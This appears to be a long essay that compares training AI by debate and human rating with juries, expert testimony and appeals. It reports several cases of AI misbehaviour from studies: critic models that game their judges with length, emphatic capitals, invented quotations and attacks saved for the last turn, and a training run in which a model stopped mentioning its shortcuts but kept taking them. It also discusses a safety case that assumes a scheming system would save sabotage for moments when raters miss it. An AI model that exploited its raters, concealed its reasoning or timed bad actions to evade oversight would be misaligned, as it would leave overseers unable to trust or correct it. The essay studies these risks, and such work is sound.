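The stable result depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic's output grew until it won on almost every problem, because length swayed the judge. Accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper. The researchers responded by capping critiques at up to 150 words and deducting reward for going over. They now think that a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

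Even the capped critic was sometimes unfair. It pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. In some runs it was told to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, and in others to make the strongest case against the solution. By the end of training, it behaved the same way under both instructions.

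Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that it mostly doesn't matter if the critic is dishonest. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth, and they accept that it may lie. After training, the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer. In a trial, a lie by either side can send the wrong person to prison, but the critic's lies in training do harm only if they teach the proposer something bad.

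A single model plays both parts, so whatever it learns about bluffing as the critic is stored in the same parameters that produce the proposer's answers. This seems worth worrying about, because the prosecutor that Wei and colleagues trained went on to fabricate in other tasks. Separate models would avoid the problem but would need twice the memory.

Another team ran a similar game in 2026 with smaller open models and saw the critic go further. A model called Qwen3-30B played both roles on school competition problems, and a weaker one, Llama 3.1 8B, judged. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a version with four turns, where it spoke second and last, it learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps the judge's verdicts got much worse, mainly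 because it had started to reject correct solutions. And yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising, and it did better than a lone proposer facing the same judge. (These curves come from a single run of each kind, and the team had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the lone proposer.)

It seems odd that a proposer could learn from a judge who is usually wrong about good answers. Some invented numbers show how it can happen:

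| | Judge accepts right answers | Judge accepts wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the critic learns to bluff | 90% | 40% |
| Afterwards | 30% | 5% |

After the change, the judge rejects most right answers. But a right answer earns six times as much as a wrong one, so the reward still favors right answers. If the critic became so effective that the judge rejected everything, the reward would no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

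A court that acquitted 70% of guilty defendants would be unacceptable, even if it also acquitted 95% of innocent ones. A verdict has to be right in the case at hand, whereas a rating used for training only has to put better outputs above worse ones. In this respect, developers need less from raters than courts need from jurors, which is reassuring.

### Whether the opponent needs training

The evidence conflicts on whether most of the benefit comes from having any critic, even an untrained one. If it does, a developer could skip training one.

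The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by selecting from a model's outputs, much as in the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 answers. For each question, a model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main experiments) wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. Each question therefore required about 52,500 outputs and cost $500, so the main set had only 28 questions, drawn from programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. This method let the researchers vary the pressure on each side separately by choosing from more or fewer outputs.

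On the programming problems, picking solutions by the judge's score alone made accuracy fall as the number of candidates grew. Adding a critic reversed this, but using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference. Adding a rebuttal helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with formal proofs, where giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate.

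Kenton and colleagues found the opposite about training the critic. Ready-made critics that stayed frozen while the proposer learned gave no better results than having no critic. The two findings can probably both be right, because the optimisation pressure was so different. Choosing the best of 20 finished solutions can only pick out a trick that one of them already contains. Many steps of training can teach a proposer a trick that works on every question, and the proposer can also learn to get around a critic that never changes. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong enough optimisation will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. Arcadia Alignment similarly say of their own null result that a better critic may help only once the proposer has begun to exploit the ordinary one.

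Their critics were also handicapped because the researchers had turned off private reasoning to save money, so a critic had to start listing flaws before it had found any. It would often raise several, retract them, and only then reach a real one, by which time the judge had good reason to distrust it. Critics that could reason privately first might have gained more from selection.

A much simpler experiment varied the judge instead. The judge had to classify an image, such as a handwritten digit, after seeing only 4 of its 36 squares. In consultancy, a lone persuader named a class and chose all four squares, while in debate an opponent chose two of them. The researchers adjusted the optimisation pressure by making the players pick at random from a set of their best moves, which ranged from the best few to every possible move.

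They first used a judge that had learned from randomly chosen squares and then stayed frozen. As the pressure on this judge rose from zero to the maximum, the lone persuader named the right class less and less often, with accuracy falling by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points across six sets of images. With an opponent, accuracy at maximum pressure was between 4.0 points lower and 1.8 points higher than at zero pressure. Then the researchers trained judges on the squares that the players chose, and debate no longer had an advantage. On handwritten digits, the lone persuader named the right class 94.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for the best version of debate.

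So in this experiment the opponent mainly protected a judge with exploitable weaknesses. A judge that had adapted to the persuader no longer needed the protection. But the judges learned from the true labels of the images, and superhuman outputs don't come with labels, so this result doesn't show that developers can train the judge and leave out the opponent. The game also used only squares of the images, with no arguments. Four random squares usually point towards the right digit, which gave the judge an honest starting point. A rater would learn very little from four random lines of a contract several thousand pages long.

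Together with the maths experiments, this suggests that an opponent in training is most useful when the judge is weaker than the proposer, can't be corrected with ground truth and faces strong pressure. Raters of superhuman outputs are in that position. Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern when they weakened their judge further by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting it to 50 words. The lone proposer exploited this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal as well slowed it more. With both, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the stronger judge had been with a critic alone.

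### A debate that the models could not learn

The results so far come from short exchanges, which don't show how to handle obfuscated arguments, such as the hundred-step case for the dam in which nobody can say which step is wrong. Prover-estimator debate is meant to handle such arguments, and Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models to debate this way.

The prover makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks the claim where the estimator seems most mistaken, breaks that one down, and continues until it reaches a claim simple enough to check. Because the estimator only has to give honest probabilities, it can express doubt about an argument without identifying which step is wrong.

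The theory assumes, among other things, that arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't overturn the whole. The case for the dam fails this test. If each of the 100 steps is 99% likely to be right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is:

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

One percentage point of doubt about each step is enough to undermine the conclusion, so an honest prover would have to find an argument less sensitive to small doubts, if one exists.

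Guan and Hou used questions about long passages of text. They trained the estimator to minimise the squared gap between its probability and the truth, as judged by a stronger model, and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's mistakes and reaching right answers. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without improving, and the prover's average reward stayed near zero or below. In a sample transcript, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave a probability close to 50% each time.

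The paper concludes that incentives that work in theory may not be learnable in practice, and that this isn't only a matter of scale. The experiment is too small to establish that. The main runs used models with one billion parameters, and the largest model, with eight billion, took four days to complete 120 rounds. By a standard measure, the prover's behaviour barely changed from where it started, so it had hardly learned anything, honest or otherwise. The experiment also didn't test hidden flaws, which are the reason for using this kind of debate. The paper does show that good incentives are useless to a model that can't yet play the game, much as the right to cross-examine is useless to a defendant who can't follow the evidence.

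### Who speaks last

Courts have always combined opposition between advocates with rules about when to speak, what to leave out and what happens to liars. Several of these rules address problems that appeared in training.

The simplest rule is the order of speaking. At trial, the last word usually goes to the side with the burden of proof, which has the harder task. In their basic form, both maths experiments gave the last word to the critic, which had no burden of proof. The critic could read the finished solution and tailor its attack, while the proposer had to write a solution that could withstand any attack. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see some merit in this order because it demands a very convincing solution, but they also think it gives the critic a clear advantage.

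Developers can choose which side gets the last word. Giving it to the proposer helped when the judge was weak but made no difference with the standard judge. It also led the proposer to fill its rebuttals with capital letters and accusations against the critic. The team whose critic learned to agree first and attack later has suggested having both sides write their final statements at the same time, so that neither can save an attack until the other can't reply. This is easy with text, though it would be awkward in court, where two lawyers can't speak at once. The team also suggests penalizing the critic heavily if the proposer can show that a critique was spurious, but someone would still have to judge whether the proposer had shown it.

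### Keeping misleading arguments from the listener

American courts also decide what jurors may hear. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury, confusing the issues, causing unfair prejudice or wasting time substantially outweighs its value as proof. A gruesome photograph of a victim's wound may help prove how the victim died, but if the defence already admits that, the photograph may do little except make jurors angry.

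The 150-word cap partly serves the same purpose, since it stops the critic from winning by sheer volume. But it is much cruder than a court judge, who weighs each item and can admit long testimony that deserves the time, because it holds a bluff and a careful explanation to the same length. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the cap may stop the critic from explaining a subtle error. This could be a serious loss for superhuman outputs, because the most important errors may take the longest to explain.

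A screening model that reads each critique and removes whatever is likely to mislead would be closer to Rule 403. When a witness says something inadmissible, the court judge can only tell jurors to disregard it, but an AI judge never sees text that a filter has removed. The critics relied on bold type and capital letters, and a few lines of software could convert every critique to plain lower-case text without changing its content. Removing misleading arguments is harder, because the screening model has to identify which arguments mislead. A proposer or critic that trains against the screening model for long enough will also learn to exploit it, as it would any other frozen judge.

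Under Rule 702, the side that calls an expert must show the judge that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The Supreme Court gave judges this gatekeeping role in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). IMS Legal, a litigation consultancy, calls this gatekeeping the primary safeguard against junk science, because jurors may give too much weight to weak evidence.

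The court in *Daubert* also expected cross-examination and opposing evidence to deal with shaky testimony that the judge let in. In an experiment that casts doubt on this, mock jurors read a trial transcript with testimony from one expert, and some also read testimony from an opposing expert. The opposing expert made them more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but no better at noticing flaws in the first expert's testimony. The Llama judge similarly rejected more of everything, including correct solutions. General scepticism decides the case in a trial, but in training it may do little damage as long as it leaves the ranking intact, as explained above.

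A developer could copy Rule 702 by testing a critic before admitting it. The critic would judge a set of answers whose correctness the developer knows, and would qualify only if it did better than the judge it would advise. Elasky and colleagues' critics helped the judge only when they met this standard. As with human experts, a critic that does well on questions with known answers may still do poorly on others.

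### When two experts help a listener who knows less

The oath and the law of perjury rest on the idea that advocates and witnesses tell the truth more often if they face a penalty for lying. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested this with 324 adults taking undergraduate classes. Participants answered maths problems from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with a minute for each. Each problem had two possible answers, and participants won 50 cents for a right one and lost 50 cents for a wrong one.

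Before each problem, the researchers picked two participants to act as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert gained 50 cents for everybody who got the problem right and lost 50 cents for everybody who got it wrong. The other had the opposite incentive. The other participants knew that the experts were opponents but didn't know which was which. In the basic version, they heard only the answer that each expert recommended. In other versions, the researchers fined experts for lying, corrected false statements before anyone heard them, or let the experts exchange up to three rounds of reasons.

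Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, then separated easy problems from hard ones, defined as those that fewer than half of people solved without experts. Estimated winnings per problem, in cents, were:

| What participants heard | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 29 | 2 |
| Two opposed experts | 25 | 13 |
| The same, with an exchange of reasons | 45 | 12 |
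| The same, with a $1 fine for lying | 44 | 36 |
| The same, with a $15 fine for lying | 53 | 40 |
| The same, with every lie corrected | 45 | 38 |
| The same, with lies corrected half the time | 50 | −9 |

(The exchange of reasons and the corrections in this table came without a fine. The figures come from a statistical model, which is why one of them exceeds the 50 cents that anyone could actually win.)

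Competition by itself did little. Participants with high maths scores won 19 cents per problem when they heard two experts, and those with lower scores won 7 cents, which was no improvement on working alone. Exchanging reasons raised the lower-scoring group's winnings to 27 cents, and the remaining gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant. This result is encouraging for juries, because trials include both reasons and rebuttals.

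The results on hard problems are less encouraging, and these are the problems that resemble rating superhuman outputs. Hearing the experts' reasons didn't help participants, who won 12 cents with reasons and 13 without. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the reasons were too difficult for most people to follow, or that the exchange turned into each expert calling the other a liar. DeepMind's critics ended up arguing in much the same way, claiming that flaws were catastrophic and irrefutable.

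Fines, however, also worked on hard problems. They changed what the experts said, so listeners didn't need to follow an argument. When the experts could exchange reasons but faced no fine, the dishonest expert lied every time.

Even a $1 fine worked, which is surprising given the sums involved. Each person whom the dishonest expert talked out of the right answer was worth a dollar, because the expert gained 50 cents instead of losing 50. With the usual audience of 11, lying paid as soon as it changed two people's answers. A fine guarantees honesty only if:

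chance of being caught × fine > gain from the lie

The most that a lie could gain was $11, so the $15 fine met this condition and the $1 fine did not. Yet the difference in truthfulness between the two was not statistically significant. Perhaps the experts underestimated how many people they could fool, or disliked lying for so little money. This result is a poor guide to how a model in training would behave. Training reinforces whatever earns more reward, and if the fine were too small, lying could still earn more than honesty.

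In the last row of the table, the researchers corrected lies only half the time and fined no one. Participants lost money on hard problems and would have done better with no experts. Correction alone didn't make experts more truthful, so plenty of lies got through, and participants presumably trusted the experts more because they knew somebody was checking. Partial checking may therefore be worse than none if it makes people more likely to believe the lies it misses.

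The experiment was much simpler than a trial. Its "experts" were students who had seen the answer, and nobody deliberated. But the simplicity makes clear its main result, that the fines worked because the researchers knew the right answer and caught every lie.

### Which lies a developer can punish

A real court is in a weaker position to punish an expert who lies. Perjury requires a knowingly false statement. A pathologist who testifies that a bruise came from a blow is giving an opinion, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the pathologist didn't believe it. For most experts, the more realistic deterrent is losing reputation and future work if a lie comes out.

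Without its penalties, the oath corresponds to an instruction to be honest. The evidence on such instructions is discouraging, since DeepMind's critic stopped following its instruction to be fair, and Wei and colleagues' prosecutor used strategies it had been told to avoid. Developers can also reward honesty directly where they know the answers. Kenton and colleagues tried this by rewarding a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether by attacking the solution or defending it. The critic improved only slowly, even though the same model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task. Either the judge was hard to persuade of the truth, or its verdicts were too noisy for the critic to learn from.

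Without ground truth, a developer can punish only detectable lies. When DeepMind's critic faced the weakened judge, it routinely made up quotations from the proposer's solution. A simple text search can catch these, and Michael and colleagues' debates already had this safeguard. A program can also redo a sum, or run code on the input that supposedly breaks it. These checks don't require understanding the argument, so they work no matter how much more capable the debaters are than the rater. They can't test a claim such as "this step doesn't follow", and the half-checked experts are a reason to worry about what a rater will assume when a genuine quotation appears next to a false claim about its meaning.

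### Disclosure, and the cost of punishing candour

Courts also prevent surprise, so that each side can prepare its questions. In federal civil cases, an expert hired to testify must usually hand over a written report before the trial that lists every opinion, the facts behind it, the expert's fee and recent cases in which the expert testified. The critic in DeepMind's game had a fair equivalent, because it could see the whole solution.

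Lawyers can't read an opposing expert's thoughts, but a model's private reasoning is text, so a developer could disclose the proposer's reasoning to the critic. A note such as "I can't prove this step, but the judge won't notice" would give the critic strong evidence against the proposer. However, the proposer would lose reward whenever it wrote such a note, so training could teach it either to prove the step or to leave out the note.

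Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives some evidence about which of these happens. It analyses a small training run, separate from Google's production models, in which a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in that reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

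This was one small run without debate, but the result is what we would expect from the fining rule. The model was penalised for shortcuts it talked about, which gave it a reason to stop mentioning them but not to stop taking them. Enforcing a duty of candour this way would penalise advocates for being candid.

The alternative is to apply the rules of debate only to what the advocates say to the judge, and not to their private reasoning. DeepMind's game was close to this. Neither the judge nor the opponent saw a player's reasoning, and the word limit didn't apply to it. The Supreme Court created a similar arrangement in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), when it gave lawyers' working notes strong protection from the other side, partly because lawyers would stop writing things down if they expected their opponents to read the notes.

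## Many quick ratings instead of one deliberated verdict

A jury may spend days on one case, while a rater can judge dozens of outputs in a morning. Jury verdicts and ratings differ in four ways, not all of which favor the jury: how long each judgment takes, whether the people judging talk to each other, how many judgments there are, and how much depends on each one.

### Minutes against days

In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people each made 100 judgments per dataset about chatbot responses, averaging just under a minute per judgment. *JudgmentBench* (2026) gives medians of 1.92 minutes for comparing outputs and 4.73 minutes for scoring them with a rubric. Choosing between two long answers to deliberately difficult questions took longer, about seven minutes in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025). Most of these times are close to the three minutes that judges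 typically spent on a search warrant.

Trials take far longer. *Lengths to Which Courts Go To Try a Case (and Possible Remedies)* (1988) covers more than 1,500 cases in nine American courts, where median trial lengths ranged from 10 to 30 hours for civil cases and from 6.5 to over 23 hours for criminal ones. Civil jurors took just over four hours on average to reach a verdict, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Civil Jury Trials in State and Federal Courts* (2007), and jurors in felony trials took longer. If ten jurors sit through a 20-hour trial and deliberate for four hours, they spend a total of 240 hours on one verdict. At the pace in *JudgmentBench*, 240 hours is enough for 7,500 comparisons.

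These hours overstate the difference, because jurors take in evidence at the speed of speech and all ten hear the same testimony. Slower judgment also isn't always better. In *JudgmentBench*, comparisons outperformed rubrics while taking less than half as long. Time matters when it limits what a rater can check. Nobody can check a contract of several thousand pages in seven minutes, though one minute may be enough to compare the tone of two emails.

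Some raters also have to work against a timer. The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers in 2025, and 69% said they had to meet average times per task. More than half of those felt that the times were often too short to do the task accurately. One worker said that time over the limit was unpaid. Another described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and give feedback. A judge who gave jurors five minutes to consider a pathologist's report would risk an appeal. The union was campaigning for better conditions and recruited people through social media and workers' networks, so unhappy workers may be overrepresented in the survey.

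The survey report also describes a change in Google's rating policy that is directly relevant to superhuman outputs. Google had encouraged raters to skip specialised content they lacked the expertise to assess, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. One worker in the survey had recently recognised a false claim in a model's answer, that ginkgo could control tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder. A rater who had never heard of the disorder could have rated the same answer highly for its clear prose.

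Developers can pay raters to take more time. For *GDPval* (2025), experts compared work from their own occupations, some by people and some by AI models, and explained their choices in detail. Each comparison took over an hour on average, yet two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Spending an hour on each of the 1.2 million or more outputs in Liu and colleagues' training run would take about 600 years of full-time work. A developer can therefore give only a sample of outputs that much attention, and has to rate the rest quickly or leave them to a model.

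### Talking and counting votes

Raters usually work alone, so they can't exchange reasons as jurors do. If one rater in eleven notices that a citation is fake, that rater's score counts for only one eleventh of the average, whereas one juror who noticed it might persuade the other ten. Discussion can also spread mistakes, for instance when a confident juror misremembers the testimony and nobody objects. The National Center for State Courts found that deliberations tended to last longer when juries were larger or had to be unanimous, which suggests that jurors spend some of the time persuading each other but doesn't show whether they persuade each other of the right answer.

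Developers could give raters each other's reasons and let them revise their scores. How much time this adds depends on the task. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, people took about five times as long to explain a judgment as to make it. But in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, a full procedure that also had raters mark particular passages took only 9% longer than choosing the better answer. The increase was probably small because raters who compare two long, difficult answers have to work out their reasons anyway. If so, collecting reasons adds the least time on difficult outputs, where other raters would benefit most from seeing those reasons.

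### What averaging removes

Without discussion, the main benefit of having many raters is that some of their mistakes cancel out. Suppose each rating has three parts:

rating = quality + shared error + individual error

Shared error is what all the raters wrongly add to an output, perhaps because they all like long answers. Individual error varies from rater to rater, because one is tired and another dislikes exclamation marks. If the individual errors are independent of each other, the average of *k* raters has:

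error variance = shared variance + (individual variance ÷ *k*)

With a shared variance of 0.25 and an individual variance of 1, this gives:

| Raters averaged | Error variance | Part due to shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 43% |
| 12 | 0.33 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.26 | 96% |

Adding raters cannot bring the variance below 0.25. A dozen raters remove most of the individual error, and after a hundred, almost all the remaining error is shared.

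Training does much the same averaging even if only one person rates each output, because the model learns from thousands of ratings. Buhl and colleagues rely on this in their safety case for debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In a version published by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, random errors by raters should average out during training, leaving only systematic errors. A developer can therefore tolerate hasty, inconsistent raters whom a court would not want as jurors, as long as they aren't all wrong in the same way.

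A persuasive model trained on ratings learns to exploit the errors that raters share. If one trick adds 2 points with one rater in 20 and another adds half a point with every rater, the first raises the average rating by 0.1 and the second by 0.5, so training favours the second. Errors peculiar to one rater give the model no consistent reward, so it can keep scoring higher only by doing better work or by exploiting an error that many raters share.

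Errors that raters share can be large. *JudgmentBench* had annotators judge 300 further pairs after reversing which output was longer, and estimated that length was associated with about 66% of people's original above-chance preference for the better outputs. Adding a hundred annotators with the same preference for length would not have corrected this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two sets of human ratings and found that raters' inconsistency was biased in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts. Those ratings concern values and have no ground truth, so some of the people removed may have had unusual opinions rather than made mistakes. Still, the result counts against treating inconsistency as harmless noise.

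Raters can also pick up a shared error from the system they are rating. One worker quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity said that supervisors told raters working on Google's models to ask Google's Gemini when they didn't know something, instead of doing their own research. If Gemini is wrong about ginkgo, every rater who follows that advice will be wrong too, and will probably approve an answer from Gemini that makes the same mistake.

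AI judges make it very easy to average many ratings, but repeated ratings from one model share more errors than ratings from different people. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts for each output, which smoothed out random variation in the judge's ratings, but a solution written to look like the judge's own verdict could still fool the judge all eight times.

### Why Condorcet's theorem gives little comfort

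The best-known mathematical argument for juries is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each juror is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority of an 11-person jury is right 75% of the time, and the majority of a 101-person jury is right 98% of the time.

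Now suppose the average accuracy is still 60%, but people share some of their errors. On three questions out of four, each person is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The fourth question is misleading, and everyone gets it wrong.

| People voting | Majority right, errors independent | Majority right, one question in four fools everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
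| 101 | 98% | 75% |

With 11 people the two columns are almost the same, so a jury-sized panel would hardly reveal the problem. With 101 people, the majority is right on nearly every ordinary question and wrong on every trap. Training on the votes then makes traps more common, because the raters approve them unanimously.

Condorcet's theorem also works in reverse, so adding people makes the majority less accurate if each person is more likely than not to be wrong. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters accepted 41.0% of wrong outputs before training and 65.1% afterwards. If raters had accepted each wrong output independently with those probabilities, a majority of 11 would have caught 73% of the wrong outputs before training and only 15% afterwards. A single rater would have caught 35% afterwards, so the developer would have caught more wrong outputs by relying on one rater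 than on the majority of 11.

Courts don't meet the theorem's conditions either. Jurors all hear the same pathologist, and after they deliberate, their votes are no longer independent. If juries do well, it must be partly for other reasons, such as hearing an opposing expert and explaining their reasoning to each other. The apparent success of twelve-person juries is therefore weak evidence that the theorem justifies trusting a large number of ratings.

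### One wrong rating convicts nobody

A wrong rating changes a model's parameters very slightly, and later ratings may reverse the change, whereas a wrong verdict can put an innocent person in prison. These lower stakes give developers options that courts mostly lack. If a rater can't decide about an output, the developer can leave it out of training, ask for more evidence, send it to an expert, or get another reading from an AI judge, which costs very little. If jurors can't agree, the usual result is a mistrial and perhaps a second trial, which is slow and expensive.

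Leaving outputs unrated does more harm when raters skip the difficult ones. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than 60% of workers at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because they were given too little time. If those tasks mostly involved long outputs, the remaining ratings would mostly cover short ones, and the developer would know least about the outputs that were hardest to check.

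The stakes also rise when a reward model learns from the ratings. A jury's mistake normally stays within one case, because the next jury doesn't study the verdict and copy it. But if raters like long answers and a reward model learns to add half a point for length, it will add half a point to every long answer it scores. *Volume and Frequency of Jury Trials in State Courts* (Hannaford-Agor and Moffett, 2023) reports an estimated 125,222 jury trials in American state courts in 2019, with about ten jurors in each. Liu and colleagues' training run had at least 1.2 million scored outputs, about as many as the number of those trials in ten years, and one model scored all of them. So although a slip by one rater matters much less than a verdict, an error shared by most raters can matter more.

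### When a small error rate is good enough

Whether developers can tolerate occasional errors depends on what the trained system does. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues uses a distinction from Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who first proposed debate. A setting is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can cause only a small amount of damage. More precisely, this quantity has to be small compared with everything at stake:

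largest possible loss from one decision × number of decisions before retraining

If an assistant makes 1,000 coding suggestions between updates, and each suggestion could cost the company at most $50, the worst loss before the developer can correct the assistant is $50,000. A large company can survive that. If the same system approves dams, a single decision could kill thousands of people, and retraining the system afterward wouldn't undo those deaths.

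UK AISI describes a setting that is meant to be low-stakes. An AI company uses a trained system for its own research. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours, sends out something like a research paper, and is then reset. Debate and retraining continue throughout to keep the error rate below a known limit. The safety case assumes that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, since a scheming system might save its bad actions for times when raters would miss them.

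The acceptable error rate then depends on how many bad actions a disaster requires. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions between resets and at most 1% of them are bad, which allows about ten. The raters' 1% error rate is good enough if ruining the research without anyone noticing would take 100 bad actions, but far too high if it would take only one.

The research paper can do more damage than an ordinary action, so it gets an extra check. A model trained to assess the paper goes through several debates about it, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every one. If each debate had an independent 50% chance of exposing a false paper, only about one false paper in 1,000 would survive ten debates. But if a flaw exploits an error that the rater makes every time, the paper passes all ten. UK AISI acknowledge that a successful saboteur would need roughly this kind of flaw, one that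 the reward would very reliably miss, and hope to show that the system can't produce one.

Two parts of the argument fail in a high-stakes setting, because a few errors are enough to cause a disaster and retraining comes too late to keep the error rate down. The developer therefore needs some other assurance that the system will also behave well after training. One idea is to have raters judge the system's proposed actions before it carries any of them out. A wrong rating would still matter, but the developer could generate many candidates and reject the doubtful ones. UK AISI expect that the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, so those are the systems for which it is least safe to assume that a single wrong rating, unlike a wrong verdict, does little harm.

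### Should raters have a burden of proof?

Courts deal with high stakes partly by requiring more proof. Suppose a wrongful conviction does harm *a* and a wrongful acquittal does harm *b*. A juror who wants to minimise expected harm should convict only if:

P(guilty) > *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

If a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal are equally bad, the threshold for conviction is a 50% probability of guilt, roughly the standard in civil cases. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad, the threshold is 91%. Courts generally avoid giving jurors a percentage for reasonable doubt. A higher threshold makes jurors wrongly convict fewer people and wrongly acquit more, but it doesn't make them better at recognising guilt.

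Training seems to call for a high threshold too, but the case is weaker for algorithms that compare each output with others for the same prompt. Elasky and colleagues pointed out that accepting a wrong output teaches the model something false, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. With these algorithms, rejecting a right output also pushes the model away from it. If an AI judge accepts four answers out of eight, the average score is 0.5. A wrong answer it accepted is 0.5 above the average and a right answer it rejected is 0.5 below, so training pushes the model away from the right answer as hard as it pushes it towards the wrong one.

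When raters accept a wrong output, the model produces more like it, whereas when they reject a right one, such outputs become rarer but the model may find another way to be right that raters accept. This supports some extra caution about accepting outputs.

With an AI judge, a developer could set the burden of proof by requiring a certain number of votes. Suppose that on a single reading the judge accepts right answers 70% of the time and wrong answers 30% of the time. If the developer requires at least seven votes from eight readings, and the errors are independent, about 26% of right answers pass but only 0.1% of wrong ones. That filter would suit a high-stakes decision, but it fails against the proposer that Kenton and colleagues trained for the same reason averaging did, since a wrong answer that misleads the judge on every reading gets all eight votes.

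Human raters could also work under a burden of proof. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI has been hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique possible replies. One of their guides calls for "helpful and accurate assistance". With a stated burden, raters would know what to do when they can't judge whether a reply is accurate. For example, they could treat any important claim they couldn't confirm as unproven, or answer "can't tell" instead of picking a winner.

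A burden like this makes most sense when someone will act on the output, because then being better than the alternatives isn't enough. It is harder to justify for ordinary training. As with the safe and unsafe dams, raters who reject everything they can't confirm will reject good work along with bad, and the model will learn to produce only work they can check. The developer would get a safer model, but might lose much of the superhuman ability that made the outputs hard to rate.

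## Appeal and the correction of wrong ratings

A burden of proof prevents some wrong verdicts, and an appeal is a second chance to catch the rest. Ordinary ratings have no equivalent of an appeal, so when a rater accepts a wrong output, training uses the score without a second check. How much this gap weakens the jury argument depends on how much appeals help, and they help less than one might expect when an expert has fooled the jury.

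### What an appeal court looks at

Suppose jurors believed a pathologist who said a bruise came from a blow, and the defence argues on appeal that the pathologist was wrong. The appeal court won't hear the pathologist again. Under *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), it asks only whether a reasonable juror could have found guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A reasonable juror can usually rely on a qualified expert, so the more convincing the mistaken pathologist was, the weaker this ground of appeal is.

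The defence has a better chance with a complaint about procedure, such as that the trial judge should have excluded the expert testimony. The appeal court can still uphold the verdict if it thinks the error was harmless because the other evidence of guilt was strong. Appeals therefore protect jurors from bad experts mostly indirectly, by giving trial judges a reason to screen experts properly.

### Appeals by people who were innocent

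*Judging Innocence* (Garrett, 2008) covers the first 200 people in the United States cleared by DNA tests after a conviction, all for rape or murder. In 133 of the cases, there were written decisions from appeals or later reviews, and courts reversed 18 of those 133 convictions (14%). Seven of the 18 were among the 12 death penalty cases, where reversals are common anyway. In the other 121 cases, courts reversed 11 convictions (9%).

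Garrett then paired each of the 121 with a randomly chosen case from the same state and period that involved the same charges but no DNA test. Courts reversed 12 of the matched cases, or 10%. So the people now known to be innocent did no better on appeal than people convicted of similar crimes, most of whom were presumably guilty.

The arguments that came closest to saying "the jury got it wrong" almost never worked:

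| Argument | Exonerees who made it | Exonerees who won on it |
|---|---|---|
| No reasonable juror could have convicted | 60 | 1 |
| The eyewitness identification was suggestive | 29 | 0 |
| New evidence shows innocence (state law) | 16 | 0 |
| The confession was coerced | 16 | 0 |
| The trial broke state rules of evidence | 80 | 6 |
| The defence lawyer was ineffective | 38 | 4 |

Forensic evidence had helped to convict 57% of the 200, but only six of the reversals had anything to do with it.

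The comparison slightly understates how well appeals work. An innocent person who won an appeal and was then acquitted didn't need a DNA test, so the 200 exclude some of the people whom appeals helped to free. With 121 cases in each group, the study could also have missed a difference of several percentage points. Judges did sometimes notice weak evidence, and in eight of the 18 reversals the court remarked that the prosecution's case was weak. But an innocent person whose jury had heard a strong but mistaken case could expect little help from an appeal.

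### Why the loser should start the appeal

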